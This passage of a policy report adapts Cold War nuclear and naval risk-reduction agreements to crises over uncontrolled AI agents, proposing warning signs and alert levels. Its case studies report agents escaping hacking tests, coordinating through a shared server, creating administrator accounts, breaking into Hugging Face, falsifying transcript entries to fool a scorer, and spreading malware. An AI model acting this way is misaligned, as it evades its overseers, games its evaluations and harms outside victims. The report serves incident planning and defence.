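The US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war specified what the two governments had to tell each other. Alberque and colleagues write that Moscow had wanted joint action against attacks by third parties, while Washington had wanted notification of accidents and of interference with warning systems. The final agreement was closer to what Washington wanted.

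| Article | What happens | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation | Notify at once; the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless |
| 3 | Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference | Notify at once |
| 4 | A planned missile launch will go beyond national territory towards the other side | Notify in advance |
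| 5 | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to avoid misinterpretation; may inform or ask |

The duties in Articles 2 and 3 apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement directs the two sides to use the hotline for urgent messages. It also requires each side to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but each side decides which measures are necessary, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation.

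Article 3 is the most useful Cold War text for planners thinking about AI. It requires the country whose warning system shows a disturbance to notify the other, even if it does not know the cause. If an AI agent overloaded a server in Russia's warning network, Russia would have to tell the United States, provided it thought the disturbance could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States could then say that it had not ordered the disturbance, or check whether an American company had lost control of an agent.

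It is doubtful that Moscow would make that call, because it would be admitting to its main rival that it was partly blind. There is little public evidence that either side has used the article in earnest. When Brezhnev complained about the false alarm of November 1979, he relied on press reports, which suggests that Washington had not told him. American lawyers could have replied that no warning system had detected anything, since the missiles existed only on a display.

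The Soviet Union made similar agreements with France and Britain in the 1970s, and India and Pakistan made one in 2007. Alberque and colleagues list none between the United States and China.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

By the late 1960s Soviet ships were disrupting American naval exercises, pushing against other vessels and shining lights at their bridges to blind the crews. The US Navy behaved in similar ways. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low past the American carrier *Essex* off Norway. Any of these encounters might have led a captain to open fire.

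The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 included several types of safeguards, which Raynova (2016) describes in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Ships must keep well clear of each other and may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Captains use agreed signals to show what they intend. Each navy gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping or aircraft, and reports collisions and other incidents through the other side's naval attaché in its own capital. The two navies meet every year to review what went wrong.

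Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that U.S. and Soviet naval staffs negotiated the treaty in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, they could agree only because the Soviets dropped the idea of fixed distances between ships and accepted general rules of conduct.

The evidence that the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) worked is better than for most safeguards. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the two navies used it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the agreement's rules around the *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement. A legal adviser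 objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach. The Americans went to Moscow for the review in May but skipped the lavish entertainment. Their hosts told them that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

Three years later the navy secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was defending his own service's agreement, and nobody can know how many clashes, if any, it prevented, but he did name specific changes on both sides. The reviews continued after the Cold War, and the two navies met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*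 (2021).

The agreement depends on captains who can follow its rules and navies that will answer for them. It also defines aircraft as manned, which leaves out drones. Britain and Russia tried to cover drones in their own version of the agreement. Their *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement*, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in June 2021, deletes the word "manned" and bans deliberate jamming of the other side's communications. It was not in force when it was published, eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

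A later US–Soviet agreement comes closer to addressing network intrusion. The text in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) covers interference with command and control networks that could harm the other side's forces. Personnel who detect such interference may notify the other side. If the notified forces find that they are causing it, they must stop quickly. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests the provision as a model for preventing cyber incidents.

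The agreement would need a lot of rewriting to cover AI agents. It applies to armed forces operating near each other in peacetime, whereas an intruding agent may belong to a company on another continent. It also requires the forces responsible for interference to stop it, which assumes that they can. But two features of its procedure are worth keeping. It lets one side report interference before anyone has proved who caused it, and it asks the other side to investigate without first admitting responsibility.

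### Routine notices

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, whose staff exchange notifications in agreed formats around the clock. Arms control requires hundreds of these routine messages, and a hotline between leaders is a poor way to send them. The staff don't have to decide whether a message is politically wise, because a treaty already requires them to send it.

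Missile tests were one of the first subjects of agreements to prevent unintended war, since a test can look like the start of an attack. Early agreements left gaps. The SALT II treaty, for example, did not require notice of single launches that stayed within national territory or of any launch from a submarine, according to a history from the Federation of American Scientists. A US-Soviet agreement of May 1988 closed those gaps for long-range missiles. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements* (2021).

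The United States and Russia still exchange these launch notices, although the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues argue that modest, clearly defined arrangements last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. Plans for a joint centre to share launch data, for instance, failed because of disputes over missile defence and trust. China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, which extends the practice to 145 states and also covers space rockets.

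A launch notice works only if it reaches the person watching the radar, and Norway's did not in 1995. Routine notices also make an unannounced launch look more alarming, even if it is an accident that no government could have announced a day ahead.

The Washington and Moscow centres have also carried at least one message about hacking. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use them for cyber incidents that threatened national security, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia about its interference in the American election. Russia denied responsibility, and it is unclear whether the warning changed anything. The case shows that governments can adapt an existing channel to a new danger without negotiating another treaty, but that the channel achieves little when the other side rejects the accusation.

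### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The United States and China set up a hotline in 1998 and signed an agreement that year on consultations about safety at sea. Neither helped Washington get a quick answer in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts for hours without reaching anyone who would discuss the crew. The crisis ended after the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without permission.

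A Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 is an even closer parallel to an uncontrolled AI agent, because it had no crew and China said the wind had blown it off course. China called it a civilian weather balloon, while the United States called it a spy balloon. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks because it had used force. The Pentagon later assessed that the balloon had not collected intelligence while it was over the country.

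The equipment worked in 2023, but China declined the call for political reasons. It had suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two presidents agreed to resume military contacts. American planners tend to see a hotline as most valuable when relations are bad, which is when Beijing has withdrawn contact. Some Chinese officials also argue that safety measures encourage American spy flights near their coast by making them less risky. Chinese officers may also be unable to say anything until the party leadership has settled on a position.

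According to Alberque and colleagues, Beijing has resisted a formal launch notification agreement with Washington because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. More encouragingly, they also report that China gave several countries, including the United States, advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024. But a planned test is easier to discuss than an embarrassing accident. Anyone relying on the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 should assume that the first call may go unanswered for hours or days.

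### Which safeguards would work for an uncontrolled agent

The table tests each safeguard against an AI agent that has escaped from a company and is moving through foreign networks. "Yes" and "no" show whether the agent would meet a condition that the safeguard relies on. A dash means the safeguard does not rely on that condition.

| Safeguard | Identifiable object? | One owner? | State custody? | Recognisable signal? | Time to talk? |
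|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks and two-person rules | No, it may copy itself | No, if others hold copies | Rarely | – | – |
| Hotline, 1963 | – | – | – | – | Usually |
| Duty to report interference with warning systems, 1971 | – | – | – | Yes, the interference | Perhaps only minutes |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No | Unclear at first | Rarely | No | Yes, at the annual review |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | – | – | – | Partly, as a cyber incident | Usually |
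| Launch notification, 1988 | No | Unclear at first | – | No | No, an escape gives no notice |
| Duty to end interference with command networks, 1989 | – | Unclear at first | Rarely | Yes, the interference | Perhaps only minutes |

The hotline, the risk reduction centres and the 1971 duty to report nuclear incidents are the safeguards best suited to crises over AI agents, because a government can use them before it knows whose agent is involved. They would not stop the agent, though, and the government receiving a message would still have to decide whether to believe it.

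Launch notification does not work for AI systems as it stands, but a different form of it could. If a government gave notice of large tests of hacking agents and described how to recognise their traffic, a foreign investigator who found an agent in a port would at least know whom to call. The notice might also help attackers imitate the test and rivals spy on it. Planners would have to weigh those risks against the week that investigators might otherwise spend guessing where the agent came from.

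### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The Incidents at Sea rules work much better against the other kind of lost control, a naval clash too fast for commanders to direct, because a robot boat has a hull, an owner and usually a flag. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre build on these rules in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. They propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for aircraft and ships.

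The agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet in disputed areas. Governments could share information about where they planned to deploy such systems, have their militaries consult about problems, and possibly open a hotline for incidents in progress. The rules need not be legally binding. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires unless someone fires at it first. In the earlier example of the unmanned boat that turned to avoid debris, this rule would have stopped state B's battery from firing.

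The best argument for the proposal is that it doesn't require inspecting a drone's code, which is not visible from outside. Anyone nearby can see whether the drone kept its distance or held its fire. Horowitz and Scharre also want rules that states would harm their own interests by breaking. They cite as a model the ban on refusing to take prisoners, because such a refusal only makes the enemy fight to the end.

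Before the First World War, prize law governed which ships a warship could attack and how it had to treat their crews. Submarines could not follow those rules without surfacing, where they were easy targets, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule against firing first could fail in the same way if the first missile is likely to sink the ship. Admirals would then have a strong reason to change the setting that enforces the rule as a crisis got worse, just when the rule was most needed.

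The CNAS paper also acknowledges that US–China incidents at sea and in the air continued after the agreements of 1998 and 2014. In a 2020 article that the paper treats as somewhat encouraging, Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement, but one officer's article is weak evidence of what his government would sign.

The proposal seems worth pursuing for drones and robot ships. It offers little help with an uncontrolled agent, which would not follow the rules and may carry no sign of who it belongs to, but Horowitz and Scharre did not design it for that. They do warn that commanders may be unable to recall an autonomous system once its communication link fails, even after leaders have agreed to stop fighting. An agreement could at least require each side to disclose when it has lost contact with a system.

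The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has started by classifying the risks that future confidence-building measures would have to address. Its 2023 report, *AI and International Security* by Puscas, sorts them into two groups. The first comes from the technology and includes unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, attacks on AI systems, and people trusting them too much. The second concerns global security and consists of miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. The report links the two by describing how a malfunction can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

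It deliberately proposes no measures and does not say which risks matter most, leaving both to a later phase of the project and to governments, so it is of limited use to somebody writing a crisis plan now. Agreed terms do matter, however, because two officials who mean different things by "malfunction" could misunderstand each other even on a clear telephone call. According to CNAS, disagreement over basic definitions helped hold back norms for cyberspace, as did some countries' wish to avoid limits on what they do there.

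### Private companies and the nuclear model

Governments built almost all these safeguards on the assumption that they own the dangerous technology. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2023 Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and may give too little weight to national interests. Nuclear weapons are physical and need large facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may be different by the time negotiators finish.

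On this view, planners who rely on nuclear models are misled into turning to the wrong people. A general can order a missile crew to stand down, but he probably can't tell a company's engineers which servers to switch off, and he may not know that the AI agent exists. Inspectors also lose their main tool. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, they could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz say no equivalent test can detect in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

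They still use nuclear precedents because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers working out measures that each could verify, with so much at stake. They also distinguish limits on weapons, which may be premature, from confidence-building measures, which rest on transparency and cooperation and don't require anyone to give up a capability.

The objection is strongest against locks, inspections and rules for military units, and much weaker against notification. Governments can announce private space launches because companies need their permission to fly. A government could also notify other states of a lost AI agent if it required companies to report the loss immediately. Without such a duty, a hotline would have been useless in the week before OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, because American officials would have had nothing to report.

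## How to tell lost control from a local malfunction

A government can't report a loss of control over an AI agent until somebody recognises it. Recognising it is hard in the first hours, because a broken server, a human hacker and an agent that nobody can stop may all set off the same alarm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

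On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices on "SI control incidents" for companies that train and test advanced agents. SI stands for super intelligence, the term a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use instead of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that such an incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it.

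This test is sensible for a company, which can read the agent's instructions, but an investigator at a foreign port usually can't read them. The test also leaves out agents that hackers have hijacked. Planners should include them, because a hijacked agent can start the same crisis and its owner may be just as unable to stop it.

### Seven warning signs

| Sign | What it suggests | Innocent or human explanation | Check | Basis |
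|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity continues after a stop order | Staff have authority over the agent but no effective control | A delayed command, a job already under way, or someone who restarted it | Withdraw its passwords and network access by a separate route, then look for new actions | Published |
| It spreads beyond one operator or country | Stopping it at its source may not be enough | A shared cloud service, or a hacker moving between victims | Find out whether it used a connection that the operator had approved | Partly published |
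| It adapts to countermeasures | Blocking one route won't end it | Software that switches to a backup server, or a human attacker | Compare the new method with the software's built-in fallbacks, then look for human instructions | Published |
| It acquires accounts or computing power | It could survive the loss of its original server | Automatic scaling, an employee's shortcut, or thieves who want free computing | Match every account and bill to a person who approved it | Published |
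| Several agents coordinate | Stopping one may leave the others at work | Copies with the same instructions behave alike, or a developer designed them to cooperate | Look for messages outside approved channels, then separate the agents and see whether they change course | Published |
| Records are unreliable | The agent may have altered the evidence | A full disk, a wrong clock, or a person hiding a mistake | Compare them with records on a system the agent couldn't reach | Published |
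| The operator can't explain or bound what happened | Nobody has effective control | The investigation has only begun, or the company is hiding something | Ask for a list of affected systems and see whether other victims turn up | Partly published |

"Published" means that a framework or proposal treats the sign, or a very similar one, as a cause for concern. The checks are inferred, and nobody has measured how often each sign turns out to be real.

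The first sign comes from an opinion article, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. It describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps changing shipments through a separate service. Because a confirmation on the screen proves very little, the check in the table is to cut off access and watch what happens.

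*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental loss of control, such as systems that interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. The main difference is that an adversarial system will adapt to work against the response, while an accidental case should end when someone breaks the connection between the systems. The framework leaves out detection, but this difference suggests that responders could test which kind they face by breaking the connection and seeing whether the problem continues. Even if it stops, the system could still be adversarial, because it might have left dormant copies, as Gruetzemacher also warns.

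OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents and getting around another company's security controls. The second trigger partly covers the sign about spreading, although the reference to other countries is inferred. The American practices specifically mention copying model weights and running models unmonitored. They also call for policies on shutting agents down when monitors fail or something tampers with them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The last sign resembles a proposal by Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) to judge AI systems by whether people can observe and contain them.

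A competent human hacker can produce most of these signs by spreading between systems, adapting, creating accounts, working with others and editing the records. The signs are therefore much more useful for ruling out a broken server than for ruling out a deliberate attack. The two that help most to rule out an attack are how the system responds to a stop order and whether the operator can explain events, and an outsider can't check either without the operator's help.

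### Signs that the case has become international

Published frameworks say little about when an AI incident becomes a matter between governments, so the signs in this table are all inferred.

| Sign | Why it matters | Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent affects a foreign government's systems | That government may see an attack on the state | The government rents space on a commercial server that the agent entered for other reasons | Find out what else was on the server |
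| It touches strategic systems, such as missile warning or military satellites | Leaders may have only minutes to decide | Equipment failure, or ordinary spying | Consult sensors and networks that don't share equipment with the affected one |
| Armed forces change their alert status | Another government may already be treating the incident as hostile | A planned exercise or an unrelated dispute | Compare the timing with exercise notices and earlier movements |
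| Official accounts conflict | Governments may be acting on different facts | Early mistakes, or a company that is still learning what happened | Compare dates and affected systems line by line |

A change in an official account isn't evidence of lying. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, then added to the statement on 29 July and 26 August as the investigation went on. A suspicious government could have presented each addition as a confession made under pressure. Dating every statement and marking what is still uncertain makes this harder.

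One sign in this table can outweigh all seven in the other. For example, if an agent gets into a missile-warning network, officials shouldn't wait to see whether it also opens accounts.

### How sure to be before acting

False alarms can do harm in several ways. Japan AISI warns that an organisation that doesn't know how far an incident reaches may suspend far more systems than it needs to. Stix and colleagues fear that people will raise the alarm over events that fall short of lost control, and that officials will come to regard the whole danger as speculative. A false warning between governments could also lead a rival state to go on alert unnecessarily.

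How much certainty officials need depends on what they are about to do. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *M* the cost of ignoring a real one, and *F* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose *M* is 100. For pausing a company's test, *F* might be 1, so a probability of just under 1 per cent that the alarm is real is enough. For putting armed forces on alert, *F* might be 50, so the probability should be at least 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is a good reason to have several alert levels.

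Most alarms will be false even if the checks are good. Imagine 1,000 alarms, of which five are real, and a check that confirms 90 per cent of the real ones but also 5 per cent of the false ones. It would confirm about 54 alarms, and only about 8 per cent of those would be real. That is ample reason to pause a test, but far too little to justify alerting an army. If a second check of the same quality used completely separate evidence, about 62 per cent of the alarms confirmed by both checks would be real.

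Nobody knows what share of loss-of-control alarms are real. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has counted 44 cases of leading companies' agents going against what their users wanted, escaping from tests or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is enough cases to stop an engineer dismissing lost control as far-fetched. But the count can't be used to estimate the share of real alarms, because it covers only confirmed incidents and leaves out false alarms.

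OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends a test if on-call staff don't answer an alert quickly. This default makes sense because interrupting a test does little harm. The same default would be reckless for military decisions, where silence from the other side should never automatically trigger an attack.

### Five alert levels

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting lost control from public information, mentions a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 developed by the research institute IST. Gruetzemacher uses three classes, but they rank the severity of catastrophes and the measures to take against them, up to shutting down power supplies. A crisis team needs levels it can use earlier, while it is still unsure whether control has been lost. The table lists five proposed levels. Their time limits are judgement calls that planners should test in exercises.

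| Level | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|
| 0: local fault | An agent does something its operator didn't intend, and ordinary shutdown or repair ends it | The operator has tested the repair |
| 1: suspected loss of control | One of the seven signs remains unexplained after an hour, or the monitors fail | A second team finds an innocent cause, using records the agent couldn't alter |
| 2: loss of control | Two signs survive their checks, activity continues after a stop order, or the agent enters another organisation's systems | Staff have stopped every known copy, replaced stolen passwords and tested the monitors and shutdown controls, and nobody has seen new activity for two weeks |
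| 3: international incident | A level 2 agent may have reached systems in another country or belonging to its government | Each affected government confirms that its systems are clean, and its list of victims matches the operator's |
| 4: interstate emergency | An agent may be inside a strategic system, armed forces change their alert status over the incident, or one government accuses another of an attack | Forces are back to normal, independent checks have cleared the strategic systems, and the governments have told each other so |

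Officials can enter a level on suspicion but need evidence to leave it. They can also skip levels. For example, an unexplained intruder in a missile-warning network justifies level 4 at once, even if it later proves to be a human spy. The levels describe how dangerous the situation is, not who is to blame, which can take much longer to establish.

The conditions for leaving level 2 borrow from the American practices, which tell operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The two-week wait, which those practices do not include, will annoy companies with a product to release, so somebody outside the project should decide when it ends.

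Related small incidents also need to be counted together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites European rules for financial firms that do this for computer failures with the same root cause. Under such a rule, three minor alarms about the same group of agents could together reach a level that none would reach alone. The paper also notes that no earlier work had tested criteria for escalating AI incidents against real cases. The Hugging Face intrusion is an obvious case to test them against.

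### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability and put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The sequence below is from OpenAI's technical report. The last column applies the proposed levels to the evidence available at each stage.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Level |
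|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs get internet access they shouldn't have, after leaving each other messages on a shared server | An OpenAI team sees some of this | 1 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test run | OpenAI's on-call staff | 1 |
| 5 July | Staff find an unauthorised administrator account and take the server offline | OpenAI's responders | 2 |
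| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents get online again by another route | Apparently nobody | 2 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face finds an intruder | 2, possibly 3 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not who ran the agents | 2, possibly 3 |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and find the link to Hugging Face | Both companies | 2, possibly 3 |
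| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | 2, possibly 3 |

OpenAI found the link nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended, and told the public a day later. By then, 23 days had passed since the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in.

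The decision of 27 June is the most instructive mistake. Staff saw that agents were using a server as a message board and a way to move around the network, connected this to the hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop it. They were right about the connection, and hacking looked normal during a hacking test, but it would have been better to compare what the agents were doing with what the test allowed. Pausing the test would have delayed OpenAI, but by the earlier arithmetic a delay is worth accepting even if the alarm is probably false.

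On 5 July the evidence was stronger, and OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. But the people leading its incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and the tests resumed two days later. A two-week wait would have kept the tests paused until 19 July. The agents might then have found the same new route two weeks later, unless staff had used the time to work out what the messages meant.

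METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if they were just identical copies that happened to make the same moves.

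Most of the other signs were present too. The agents spread to Hugging Face and to an outside customer's rented computer, and used an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. They adapted when OpenAI closed their first route to the internet. They also created administrator accounts, 22 of which responders removed on 20 July. The agents collected passwords from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions. Such regions are often in different countries, which is why the table allows for level 3. None of the other international signs appeared in July.

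About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries that agents had produced. All the falsification METR found was small in scale, but it couldn't rule out having missed more. The false entries were meant to fool the automated scorer that marked the agents' test, and METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The agents also didn't seem inclined to alter their chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Investigators could therefore compare the transcripts with a second record, but future agents might not leave one.

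The first sign in the table, defying a stop order, was missing during the attack because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to stop, so nobody gave an order. A planner who waits for open defiance would have missed the most serious case so far. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI still had the authority to end the attack and probably the technical means, but it had lost effective control because it didn't know about the attack in time to use them. The case probably wouldn't count as lost control under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control wasn't extremely costly.

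The attack on Hugging Face also falls between Gruetzemacher's two categories. The agents knew it was outside their task, and they worked around security controls. But METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, often because their assigned tasks were impossible. They weren't seeking power for its own sake. Hugging Face still had to rebuild its servers, and a foreign ministry attacked in the same way would have cared little about the agents' motive.

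Even the end of the incident is partly unexplained, because METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. Nothing suggests that this version was attacking anyone, but its discovery shows why a first assurance that every copy has stopped needs checking.

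METR's findings have limits. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the large amount of material. They couldn't run the main model involved, and their remit didn't cover how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also says it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The report is much better evidence than a company's own account, but a hostile government would point to each of these limits.

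### Other breaches during tests

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in which their models got out of tests and affected real systems. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's first disclosure, on 30 July, involved three organisations and misconfigured tests going back to April. One model had published malicious software, which ran on 15 systems.

Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), a secondhand account, traces the companies' incidents to an Israeli contractor, Irregular, whose test environments were connected to the real internet although the models were told they were in a simulation. According to the article, Irregular told the companies in late July, and they disclosed the incidents one by one over seven weeks. The article also counts the Hugging Face intrusion among these cases, which conflicts with OpenAI's account of a test inside its own research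 environment.

If the description of Irregular's tests is right, those models may have been doing roughly what their instructions said, against targets they had reason to think were fake. Their behavior would then be closer to a human mistake than that of the agents in the Hugging Face case, which knew they had gone outside their task. A victim would see the same break-in in both cases. It might also struggle to work out whom to contact, since an American company had built the model and an Israeli one was running the test.

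The staggered disclosures could also cause trouble between governments. Four announcements over seven weeks look like four separate incidents, and a foreign intelligence service might reasonably conclude that American companies were losing control of one system after another. A joint statement about the contractor would have been more accurate and less alarming.

The UK's AI Security Institute handled a similar problem faster. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Eurasia Review. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval, but the project's maintainer refused. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found no resulting harm.

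In this case the operator was a government body. If the agent had succeeded and the project's users had included a foreign ministry, that ministry could have correctly traced malicious code to the British state. Government laboratories that run such tests need to be able to show quickly what they told the agent to do.

### What a foreign government can see

Hugging Face was the victim and had skilled staff, but it still understood only part of the attack. Its announcement of 16 July correctly said that autonomous agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, and its logs held more than 17,000 events. But the company didn't know which AI model was involved, and wrote that the attacker might have used either a hosted model with broken safeguards or an open model without any. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't mention that the operator might be unaware of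 the attack. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an agent framework with no named owner.

Of the seven signs, Hugging Face could see agents spreading through its systems, collecting passwords and apparently working together. It couldn't see the signs that best separate lost control from a deliberate attack, which are whether anyone had ordered the agents to stop, whether the developer's records were sound, and whether the developer could explain what had happened.

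During Hugging Face's investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own servers. Government response teams should have such a model ready in advance, particularly if they would otherwise depend on a company in the country they suspect.

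A foreign government usually knows less than the victim. Under the American practices, companies should share information about control incidents with NIST and the National Security Agency and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as is feasible, but this is voluntary. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with developers' staff and resident inspectors inside the companies, but these measures would mainly help the company's own government. A rival would probably treat anything it learned from that government as selective.

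The United States and China have particularly little insight into each other's AI risks, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. As an exception, the column cites a report by an American firm, Frontier Security, that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in a test environment. Outsiders can learn something about a model by testing it, but not whether a particular copy is out of control today. Somani and colleagues point out that people can modify and run openly released models with little oversight, so there may be no developer watching.

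Developers have access to more of the signs, but they don't always recognise them first. Hugging Face had known for several days that agents had attacked it when OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. The exchange took a few messages between companies that had no reason to distrust each other. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, it would have had to show some of its evidence to the country it suspected, and its intelligence service would probably have objected.

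## How to respond before the cause is known

A government that finds an intruder in its power grid will probably have to act before it learns who sent it, or whether anyone did. An American exercise suggests what officials would want to do in the meantime, and how serious their mistakes could be if they guessed the culprit too early.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players discussed options that their imaginary staffs had prepared.

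In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is behind them. The players have to recommend a response and ways to prevent another attack.

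The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are starting to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior decision-makers in the US government, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups. The fourth group consisted of eleven current or former officials, while the third had eleven analysts and one member of government staff. The published results don't separate the groups, so they don't show whether experienced officials chose differently from analysts.

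### Responses that excluded one another

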